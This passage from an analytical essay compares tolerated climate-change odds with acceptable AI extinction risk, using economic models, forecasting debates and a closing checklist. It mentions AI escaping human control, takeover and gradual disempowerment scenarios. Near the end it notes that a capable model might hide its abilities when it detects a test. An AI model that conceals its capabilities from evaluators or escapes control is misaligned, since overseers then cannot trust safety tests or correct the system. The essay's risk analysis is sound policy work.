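A supporter of rapid AI development could still use the British limit honestly by rejecting Hubinger's forecast in favor of the superforecasters' 1 in 20,000 a year, which is below the limit of 1 in 9,000. But that limit applied to the risk of a hotter world that most people would probably survive, so an equivalent limit for extinction should be much stricter.

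### Do the climate odds excuse AI risk?

Few authors, if any, argue in print that weak climate policy justifies taking large risks with AI, but other arguments can imply it. Starr's method of inferring acceptable risk from people's behavior would do so if one ignored its treatment of involuntary risks. Stelling and colleagues found that several AI companies measure the risk from their models relative to what competitors have already released, and warn that this could weaken standards across the industry. Using climate change as the baseline would follow the same logic.

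The best case for the argument is consistency. A society that accepts one risk for the sake of cheap energy would need to explain why it forbids an equal risk with larger potential benefits. But this reasoning requires the risks to be equal, and by Hubinger's or Ord's estimates, the risk from AI is much larger. Holding AI to the same yearly standard as the climate would therefore require a large reduction in AI risk.

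### Do societies tolerate too much of both?

Critics of climate targets with roughly even odds of failure, such as Spratt, Dunlop and the British actuaries, think governments have let the danger grow too large. Their complaint is easy to apply to AI. Growiec and Prettner conclude that humanity faces excessive existential risk because it spends far too little on AI safety. Axios makes the point for a general audience, writing that almost nobody would tolerate a 10 percent risk from a plane, a drug or a reactor.

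Because extinction kills everyone, a 1 percent yearly chance of it gives each person at least a 1 percent yearly chance of dying, which is a hundred times the British nuclear ceiling. One percent is also about the average yearly death rate in a rich country, so if Hubinger is right, AI roughly doubles an average person's chance of dying in the next year. These comparisons count only people alive now and give no extra weight to the end of humanity.

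This reading fits the evidence on climate policy better than the excuse does, since governments mostly ended up with the climate odds without choosing them. But such odds can't serve as a limit for AI, so the critics need another source for their number, such as nuclear regulation or a cost-benefit analysis.

### Does climate spending set a standard for AI safety?

The comparison can also consider how much people have paid to reduce a danger. The International Energy Agency put clean energy investment at about $2.2 trillion for 2025, or nearly 2 percent of world output. The total includes renewables, nuclear power, grids, storage and energy efficiency.

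There is no equivalent annual count of spending on AI safety. Growiec and Prettner cite an estimate that people spent around $50 million on reducing catastrophic AI risks in 2020. The total has surely risen since, though companies' safety work is hard to separate from ordinary product development. Even if spending had grown a hundredfold, to $5 billion, the world would still invest more than 400 times as much in clean energy.

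That ratio exaggerates how much people pay to avoid a climate catastrophe. Most clean-energy investment provides electricity, transport or heating that people would have paid for anyway, often more cheaply than fossil fuels would. The extra cost of better climate odds is a fairer measure. In the 2013 study by Rogelj, McCollum and colleagues, reducing the chance of exceeding 2 °C from one in two to one in three would cost about half a percent of output. Even that spending would reduce ordinary climate damage as well as the risk of catastrophe.

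In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones makes a similar argument from a different precedent. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the United States gave up about 4 percent of a year's output in response to a disease that killed roughly 0.3 percent of those infected. Jones suggests that a similar sacrifice might be worthwhile if the risk from AI is at least as large. He concedes that nobody thinks 4 percent was the ideal response to Covid-19, so the precedent, like climate spending, shows what a society was willing to do but not what it should have done.

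Jones therefore calculates the right amount directly. If *s* is the share of output that people spend on reducing the risk, the best choice satisfies

*s* ÷ (1 − *s*) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent. Jones cautiously sets this at 0.01. He puts the risk at 1 percent over the next decade or two. He values an average American's remaining life at 180 years of consumption, based on the $10 million that government agencies use to assess safety rules. Multiplying the three gives 0.01 × 0.01 × 180 = 0.018, so people should spend about 1.8 percent of output on AI safety each year.

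In Jones's full model, the best share of output to spend on reducing the risk is 15.8 percent under the central assumptions, and it exceeds 1 percent in most of the cases he tries. These results give no weight to future generations. Spending stops being worthwhile mainly when the risk is low and money does little to reduce it. The weak point is the estimate of how effective spending would be, because Jones had no data for it. His central case assumes that half of the risk can't be removed at any price, and that spending a full year's output would remove half of the rest.

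Jones notes that the method would also work for climate change. Ord's estimate of the climate risk is about 1 in 10,000 per decade. With the other cautious values unchanged, the formula gives 0.018 percent of output, or around $20 billion a year for the whole world. That is about a hundredth of the $2.2 trillion invested in clean energy. People and companies therefore can't be making these investments mainly to prevent extinction, and the total is a poor guide to what they would pay for that purpose.

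### The highest extinction risk that growth could justify

Precedents leave out the benefits of AI, which might be enormous. Economists have tried to include these benefits by asking what chance of extinction people should accept in return for much faster growth.

In Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, each year of using advanced AI raises consumption by 10 percent but carries a 1 percent chance of killing everyone. The economy should keep using it as long as

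yearly extinction risk × value of a year of life ≤ yearly growth

with the value of a year of life expressed in years of consumption. For an average American it is about 6, so the cost of another year is 1 percent × 6 = 6 percent of consumption. That is less than the 10 percent gain, and people should go ahead. But richer people have more to lose by dying, and they should stop when the value of a year of life reaches 10.

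When the value of life reaches 10 depends on risk aversion, *η* in Weitzman's theorem. If *η* is 1, doubling consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing however rich people already are. The value of life then rises so slowly that people should run the AI for 40 years, until they are 55 times richer. The chance of extinction over those 40 years is 1 − *e*^(−0.4), or about 33 percent.

The match with the carbon budget is a coincidence, so it isn't independent support for tolerating a one-in-three risk. If the yearly risk is 2 percent instead of 1 percent, the risk in the first year is equivalent to losing 12 percent of consumption, which exceeds the gain, so people should never switch the AI on. If *η* is 2 and the yearly risk is 1 percent, they should stop after four and a half years, having become 57 percent richer at a 4 percent risk of extinction.

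Jones also considers a single gamble, in which AI either kills everyone immediately or brings lasting growth. Growiec and Prettner analyse a similar choice, with growth of up to 40 percent a year. In both models, the highest tolerable risk is

1 − (wellbeing without AI ÷ wellbeing with safe AI)

where wellbeing is added up over the whole future, with later years discounted. The table gives the results. The figures for Growiec and Prettner use their main assumptions of 30 percent growth and a 3 percent discount rate. Jones calculated his 35 and 57 percent with *η* at 1.01, which is close enough to 1 to make little difference.

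| Model | *η* = 1 | *η* = 1.5 | *η* = 2 | *η* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jones, 10% growth | 35% | – | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Jones, unlimited consumption at once | 100% | – | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| Jones, 10% growth and half the death rate | 57% | – | 29% | 26.5% |
| Growiec and Prettner, 30% growth | 45% | 0.28% | 0.001% | – |

Risk aversion, *η*, has the largest effect. When *η* is above 1, wellbeing has a ceiling, and people in rich countries are already fairly close to it. Even unlimited consumption would then add little to their wellbeing compared with what they would lose through extinction. Jones considers values above 1 more realistic, as do Growiec and Prettner. At 1 or below, people should accept any risk short of certain extinction in return for unlimited consumption, which Jones finds unappealing.

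But risk aversion can't explain why the two models' results differ by a factor of more than 4,000 when *η* is 2 in both. Most of that gap comes from the assumed value of a year of life. Growiec and Prettner measure consumption as a multiple of the minimum people need to survive, and their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that minimum. This looks like yearly consumption in dollars, which would put the minimum at one dollar a year. As a result, a year of life in their model is worth about 430 years of consumption when *η* is 1.5, and about 47,000 when *η* is 2. Jones's figure is 6 years of consumption, based on what Americans and their government pay to reduce the risk of death.

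If Growiec and Prettner used Jones's value of life and changed nothing else, their formula would give a tolerable risk of about 16 percent when *η* is 1.5 and 8 percent when it is 2. Their figure of 0.28 percent therefore deserves much less confidence than its precision suggests. Jones's range of 2 to 5 percent has a better empirical basis, though he took the value of life from small everyday risks, and people may want far more protection from a danger that would kill everyone. He acknowledges that many people consider a 10 percent chance of extinction worse than the certain death of 10 percent of the population, but his model treats the two as equal.

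Longer lives would raise the tolerable risk more than faster growth would. If AI halved the death rate, so that people lived for 200 years on average instead of 100, the tolerable risk at *η* = 2 would rise from 4.9 to 29 percent. Extra years of life are valuable even to people who gain little from more consumption. The strongest economic case for accepting the risk from AI therefore depends on medical progress, and it weakens if people could get much of that progress from safer or more limited systems.

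All these limits come from comparing risky AI with no advanced AI at all. If there are other options, people should accept much less risk. Growiec and Prettner find that with *η* at 1, a society should tolerate a 45 percent chance of extinction if the only alternative is no advanced AI. But if it could buy safe AI, it should give up 87.5 percent of its consumption every year to remove a 10 percent chance of extinction. Jones also notes that waiting might be best while researchers can still reduce the risk.

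Hubinger's 10 percent is well within the limit Jones finds for *η* = 1, but above his limits for *η* of 2 or 3 unless AI also greatly extends life. Whether the risk is acceptable therefore depends heavily on whose attitude to risk is used. The people building AI may be unusually willing to take risks. Jones told the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR) that they "may not have the average person's risk tolerance".

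## Where the comparison with AI fails

Climate and AI odds are easy to compare when they are in the same units, but the risks differ in at least six ways that affect how much AI risk people should tolerate. Most of these differences are reasons to set a stricter limit on AI risk than the climate odds suggest, though some are weaker reasons than they first seem.

### Where the probabilities come from

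Climate scientists can check old forecasts against the warming that followed. Hausfather, Drake and colleagues (2020) did this for 17 projections made between 1970 and 2007 in *Evaluating the performance of past climate model projections*. According to NASA, ten closely matched observed warming up to 2017, and 14 did after correcting for differences between assumed and actual greenhouse gas levels.

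Nobody can check forecasts of human extinction this way. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should not base policy on these forecasts. Forecasters have no past AI catastrophes to count, so they would need a reliable theory instead. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids because they have observed thousands of small impacts and understand the physics. AI risk depends on future inventions and on how people govern them, and no theory predicts those.

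Estimates of catastrophic risk from AI have to rest on personal judgement, which varies widely. In a long forecasting tournament in 2022, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12 percent or more, and another quarter put it at 0.25 percent or less.

A track record is little help in deciding which forecaster to trust about very unlikely events. Suppose one forecaster always gives the true probability, and another does too, except when it is below 1 percent, in which case the forecast is 1 percent. The second would overstate a one-in-a-million risk 10,000-fold. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that, under a common scoring rule, it would take around 100 million forecasts to show reliably which forecaster was better. They also suspect that published estimates are too high, partly because people who already worry about AI are more likely to study its dangers.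 They conclude that governments should not restrict AI development on the basis of such estimates, since a state that limits people's freedom owes them a justification they can reasonably accept.

The philosopher Huw Price argues in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) that the more disastrous a failure would be, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. This puts the burden of proof on those who would dismiss the risk. Emergency departments treat many harmless chest pains as possible heart attacks because missing a real one is so dangerous. Courts accept the opposite kind of error, letting some guilty people go to avoid convicting innocent ones. Narayanan and Kapoor in effect give AI developers the protection that courts give defendants, while Price would handle a possible catastrophe the way doctors handle chest pain.

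Price's view fits the danger better, because wrongly restricting AI would delay its benefits, whereas wrongly permitting it could kill everyone. But his principle shows only that governments should take the risk seriously, not how much of it they should accept. He suggests the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, about 1 in 10 million flights, as a very crude upper bound. It isn't clear what the equivalent of a flight would be for AI. It could be a new model, a year of use or a single conversation.

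Wide disagreement is also a poor reason to assume that a risk is low. Someone who gave equal weight to estimates of 0.25 and 12 percent would arrive at just over 6 percent, because the high estimate accounts for nearly all of the average. Only evidence that the high estimates mostly reflect bias would change that. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* adds that people take nuclear war seriously even though skilled forecasters' estimates of the yearly risk of dying in one have differed by a factor of ten.

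The climate odds are also less objective than they look. The World Climate Research Programme is reassessing how much warming each tonne of CO2 causes and will use expert judgement as well as measurements. *Uncertainty in climate science and climate policy* (2014) objects that the IPCC's guidance on uncertainty never defines "probability". More importantly, the successful tests were of temperature forecasts, but the chance of a climate catastrophe rests on judgement too.

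When risk estimates are poor, developers should add a safety margin, even though the amount of risk people should bear stays the same. If an estimate could easily be ten times too low, a developer who must keep the risk below 1 in 1,000 should aim for an estimated risk of 1 in 10,000. Better evidence would allow a smaller margin. Narayanan and Kapoor make reducing uncertainty a major goal of policy in *AI as normal technology*, a later essay for Columbia University's Knight Institute.

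### Whether people get a second chance

Warming builds up over decades, so governments have time to adjust their policies. Under the Paris Agreement they submit new pledges every five years and can tighten them if the climate turns out to be more sensitive than expected. By contrast, if an AI system escaped human control, there might be nobody left with the power to correct the mistake.

Being able to correct failures can make a plan much safer. Suppose a plan has a 10 percent chance of failing, but people would notice four out of five failures in time to fix them. The chance of disaster is then 2 percent. A plan that gives no warning would need a 2 percent chance of failing to be equally safe, so the limit on its chance of failure should be five times stricter.

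An AI catastrophe might not be sudden, however. Atoosa Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) contrasts "decisive" risks, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system, with "accumulative" ones, in which many smaller harms weaken society until a shock causes a collapse it can't recover from. She compares this to greenhouse gases, where each emission seems minor but the total can change the climate irreversibly.

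Kasirzadeh's example is set in 2035. Fake videos have made it nearly impossible to tell what is true, surveillance has eroded trust in governments, and automated trading has made markets fragile. A cyberattack then cuts off power across three continents. Markets crash, distrust prevents countries from responding together, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. None of this requires superintelligence. She answers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without humanity dying out by arguing that the modern world is far more interconnected.

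People could also lose control without a collapse. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes how AI could slowly replace people in the economy, culture and government until institutions no longer serve human interests. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts such a loss as permanent if people have no realistic way to regain their influence, even if they remain alive and prosperous.

Petr Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that these scenarios include feedback that makes things worse but none that makes them better. People who lose jobs or freedoms tend to resist. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811–1812, and Hollywood writers demanded rules on AI in their 2023 strike. He is right that a slide into disaster with no serious opposition is implausible, but opposition can fail. The machine-breakers had little lasting effect, and decades of climate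 protest have not yet made global emissions fall. Slow harms may attract less opposition because, as *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) argues, they are harder to picture than a single catastrophe.

Some dangers of climate change can develop slowly and still be impossible to correct. People may have decades to keep an ice sheet from tipping, but no way to save it once it tips.

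Economic models often allow a higher risk for slow dangers for a different reason. The 0.28 percent limit that Growiec and Prettner calculate for immediate extinction rises to about 1.2 percent if extinction would come 50 years later. Their 3 percent discount rate explains nearly all the difference, since it makes a loss in 50 years count for less than a quarter as much as the same loss today. This adjustment is unjustified if later deaths matter as much as earlier ones.

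Sudden AI risks therefore need a stricter limit than climate risks of the same size and severity. Gradual AI risks need about the same limit as climate risks, provided it covers the total risk as it accumulates and not just each product separately.

### Reducing an old risk or permitting a new one

Fossil fuels provide about four-fifths of the world's energy, and no available option completely removes the climate danger people already face. A climate target determines how quickly to reduce that danger, whereas a risk tolerance for more powerful AI would permit developers to add one. Similarly, a surgeon may offer an operation with a 10 percent chance of death to a dying patient, but would not offer it to a healthy volunteer.

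One reply is that AI is no longer new. In 2025, the AI Futures Project cited a study in which 76 percent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions and a survey in which about half of government employees used AI at least several times a week. Taking AI away would now be disruptive, much as taking away petrol would. But a limit on more powerful models would leave today's models in place. The reply is stronger when applied to Kasirzadeh's accumulative risks, which come largely from everyday use.

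Another reply, made in the comments on *On extinction risk over time and AI*, is that humanity could already die out in other ways, so AI changes an existing risk instead of creating one. The essay's author partly agrees, and accepts that building AI would be justified if it convincingly lowered the total risk.

Ord's estimates suggest that this condition is demanding. He puts total existential risk at about 1 in 6, including 1 in 10 from AI, which leaves roughly 7 percent for all other dangers, such as pandemics and nuclear war. By those figures, even an AI that eliminated every other danger would leave humanity at slightly greater risk than if nobody had built it.

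Regulating new risks more strictly than existing ones can backfire. American air-pollution law set tougher standards for new power stations than for old ones, which gave owners a reason to keep the dirtier old ones running. Strict rules for new AI models could similarly keep people on older models with weaker safeguards. But regulators should not relax the rules just because people have come to depend on a system, since that would give developers an incentive to release systems widely before anyone had assessed the danger. Powerful new models therefore need a stricter limit than the climate comparison suggests, while the limit for models already in use should be close to what it suggests.

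### Who would have to stop

Billions of people cause emissions when they heat their homes, travel and eat. Cutting those emissions quickly would require some 200 governments to act, and a sudden halt to fossil fuels would leave many people without food or heat. By contrast, a handful of large companies control most leading AI research, as Jedlička notes. They could stop training more powerful models without switching off the ones people already use.

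The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, wants strict regulation to start in the United States, where the leading companies are, with binding international agreements soon afterwards. He doubts that China's leaders want to destroy the world any more than America's do.

Agreement may be harder to reach than one would expect from the small number of companies. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues that AI moves faster than climate change, involves more diverse actors and has more immediate effects on competition. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) points out that nuclear weapons require rare materials, whereas AI models spread cheaply once a developer releases the weights, the numbers that determine a model's behavior.

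Both descriptions are accurate, but they apply at different stages. Training a leading model takes so much computing power that few organisations can afford it, while copying a released one costs almost nothing. Governments can therefore take advantage of the small number of developers only before a model's weights become public.

A company might still say that stopping alone would achieve nothing because its rivals would carry on. Häggström thinks this reasoning helps to explain the AI race. He also describes how OpenAI's founders distrusted DeepMind, and how distrust of OpenAI then led to the creation of Anthropic and xAI. Governments make a similar excuse about emissions, but the excuse is weaker for AI companies because one leading developer could cause a catastrophe by itself, whereas a small country's emissions barely affect the climate.

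*The AI Risk Spectrum* finds a more hopeful precedent in the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. The treaty succeeded because scientists agreed on the danger, industry had substitutes, and poorer countries received financial help. AI experts agree less about the danger, and it is uncertain whether safer kinds of AI could replace the riskiest ones.

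People should reduce a risk further when it is easier to reduce. The small number of AI developers therefore supports a stricter limit on risk from AI than on risk from climate change, but the limit would have to bind every developer.

### Who benefits and who bears the risk

The best argument for a looser limit is AI's potential benefits. If AI cured major diseases, people might reasonably accept more risk for it than for cheap energy they could get from other sources. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said he would accept a 2 percent chance of extinction, which he calls his "Faust parameter", partly because AI might save humanity from other dangers.

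Häggström compares AI developers to a taxi driver who offers to jump a drawbridge as it opens. The jump would save five minutes but has a 1 percent chance of killing all four people in the car. Any sane passenger would refuse. He acknowledges that AI could do far more good than saving five minutes. But it could also kill eight billion people instead of four, nobody knows the probability, and AI developers, unlike the driver, don't ask the people they put at risk. He thinks these differences give AI developers even more reason for restraint.

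The number of people doesn't support that conclusion as clearly as Häggström suggests, because AI could also benefit billions. Each person still faces some chance of death in exchange for some expected gain. The larger number matters more if extinction is worse than the sum of the individual deaths, for example because it prevents all future lives. Häggström prefers not to base his argument on future generations, because he considers the risk to people alive now reason enough to act.

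He also calculates that a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone amounts to 8,000 expected deaths. He doesn't treat this figure as decisive, because philosophers disagree about how to weigh tiny probabilities of enormous harm. But he believes the actual risk is at least 10 percent, far above any level he would accept.

A limit on the risk from each new model can also allow a much larger total risk. If every release carried Aaronson's 2 percent risk, extinction would be more likely than not after 35 releases. *On extinction risk over time and AI* concludes from similar reasoning that people must refuse all such risks now, because accepting them repeatedly makes extinction nearly certain. But extinction becomes nearly certain only if the risks don't shrink fast enough. If the first risk were 2 percent and each later one were half the one before, the total would never reach 4 percent. One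 commenter adds that a successful AI might make the world so safe that nobody would need to take such a risk again.

A limit on AI risk should cover the total from all releases, as a carbon budget covers all the world's emissions rather than each power station's separately. If 35 releases shared a 2 percent limit equally, each could carry a risk of only about 0.06 percent.

AI will probably benefit investors more than workers, as Jedlička notes. In Jones's model, if a year of life is worth six years of consumption, someone whose consumption grows by 10 percent a year because of AI should accept a yearly extinction risk of up to about 1.7 percent. That limit falls to about 0.3 percent for someone who gains only 2 percent, and to zero for someone who gains nothing. A limit based on the average gain would expose many people to more risk than their own gains justify. Sharing the gains more widely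 would make a higher limit easier to defend.

Climate change is unfair too, since many of the people it harms most have emitted very little. But voters have argued about climate policy for decades, even if nobody asked them to accept particular odds. Häggström sees no comparable public decision on AI. He wants elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. He doesn't think every individual should have a veto, as patients do in medicine, because one person could then block any large project.

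Large benefits can justify a looser limit on catastrophic risk from AI, but unequal gains and the lack of public consent favour a stricter one. Which matters more depends on how much of the benefit safer systems could provide.

### When the forecast changes the outcome

Climate scientists can hold policy fixed, as they do in current-policy projections. They can then compare such a projection with one based on stricter policies to see how much the extra effort would achieve.

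AI has no obvious equivalent to a scenario without climate policy. A reader commenting on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay points out that companies try to make their systems controllable because customers want products that follow instructions. AI progress without any safety work is therefore hard to imagine, unlike a power station without any climate policy. The reader concludes that probabilities of AI catastrophe are useless.

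A forecaster can estimate the chance of catastrophe conditional on a company releasing a particular model with particular safeguards. Climate scenarios are conditional in the same way, and *Quantifying Decarbonization Speed Across Climate Scenarios* (2026) notes that they usually come without any estimate of their likelihood.

Forecasts can also change people's behaviour. Jedlička gives the example of a healthy bank that fails because customers expect it to and withdraw their money. A warning about AI could have the opposite effect and prevent the disaster it predicts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the risk is 10 percent if nobody worries, and that each percentage point in a published forecast prompts enough safety work to lower the risk by 0.8 points. A forecast of 10 percent would reduce the actual risk to 2 percent, while a forecast of 2 percent would leave it at 8.4 percent. Only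 a forecast of about 5.6 percent would turn out to be correct. If a forecast is low because it assumes that safety work will be done, it can't justify cutting that work.

Any limit should therefore apply to the risk that remains with specified safeguards in place, and somebody has to check that those safeguards work. Häggström doubts that current tests are good enough. No finite set of tests covers every situation a model will meet, and a capable model might hide its abilities when it detects a test. These problems are another reason for a wide safety margin, though they don't directly make the limit stricter or looser than the climate figure.

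### A checklist for claims based on climate odds

Suppose an AI company argued that a 10 percent chance of its next model causing a catastrophe is acceptable because governments plan around a one-in-three chance of exceeding 2 °C of warming. The table shows whether this argument holds.

| Question | Answer for the company's claim |
|---|---|
| Do both probabilities describe equally bad events? | No. Missing 2 °C could mean warming of 2.1 °C, while "catastrophe" could mean anything from mass death to extinction. |
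| Do they cover the same period and all sources of the risk? | No. The climate odds cover the whole world's emissions for decades. The company gives no period and counts only one model. |
| Did a responsible body accept the climate odds? | No. The two-in-three figure began as a scientific convention. |
| How reliable is the AI estimate? | Unknown. The company gives no method and no safety margin. |
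| Could people correct a failure? | Possibly not, if the model caused a sudden disaster. |
| Would the limit reduce an existing risk or permit a new one? | It would permit a new one. |
| Who could prevent the risk, and at what cost? | The company could withhold the model, and people could keep using existing ones. |
| Who benefits, and did the people at risk have a say? | The company benefits directly. It has not asked anyone else. |
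| Which safeguards does the estimate assume? | The company names none. |

The mismatch between the events is enough to defeat the claim. Using Ord's 1 in 1,000 for an existential climate catastrophe instead would not help if the company's "catastrophe" is equally severe, because a 10 percent risk from a single model would be a hundred times the climate figure.
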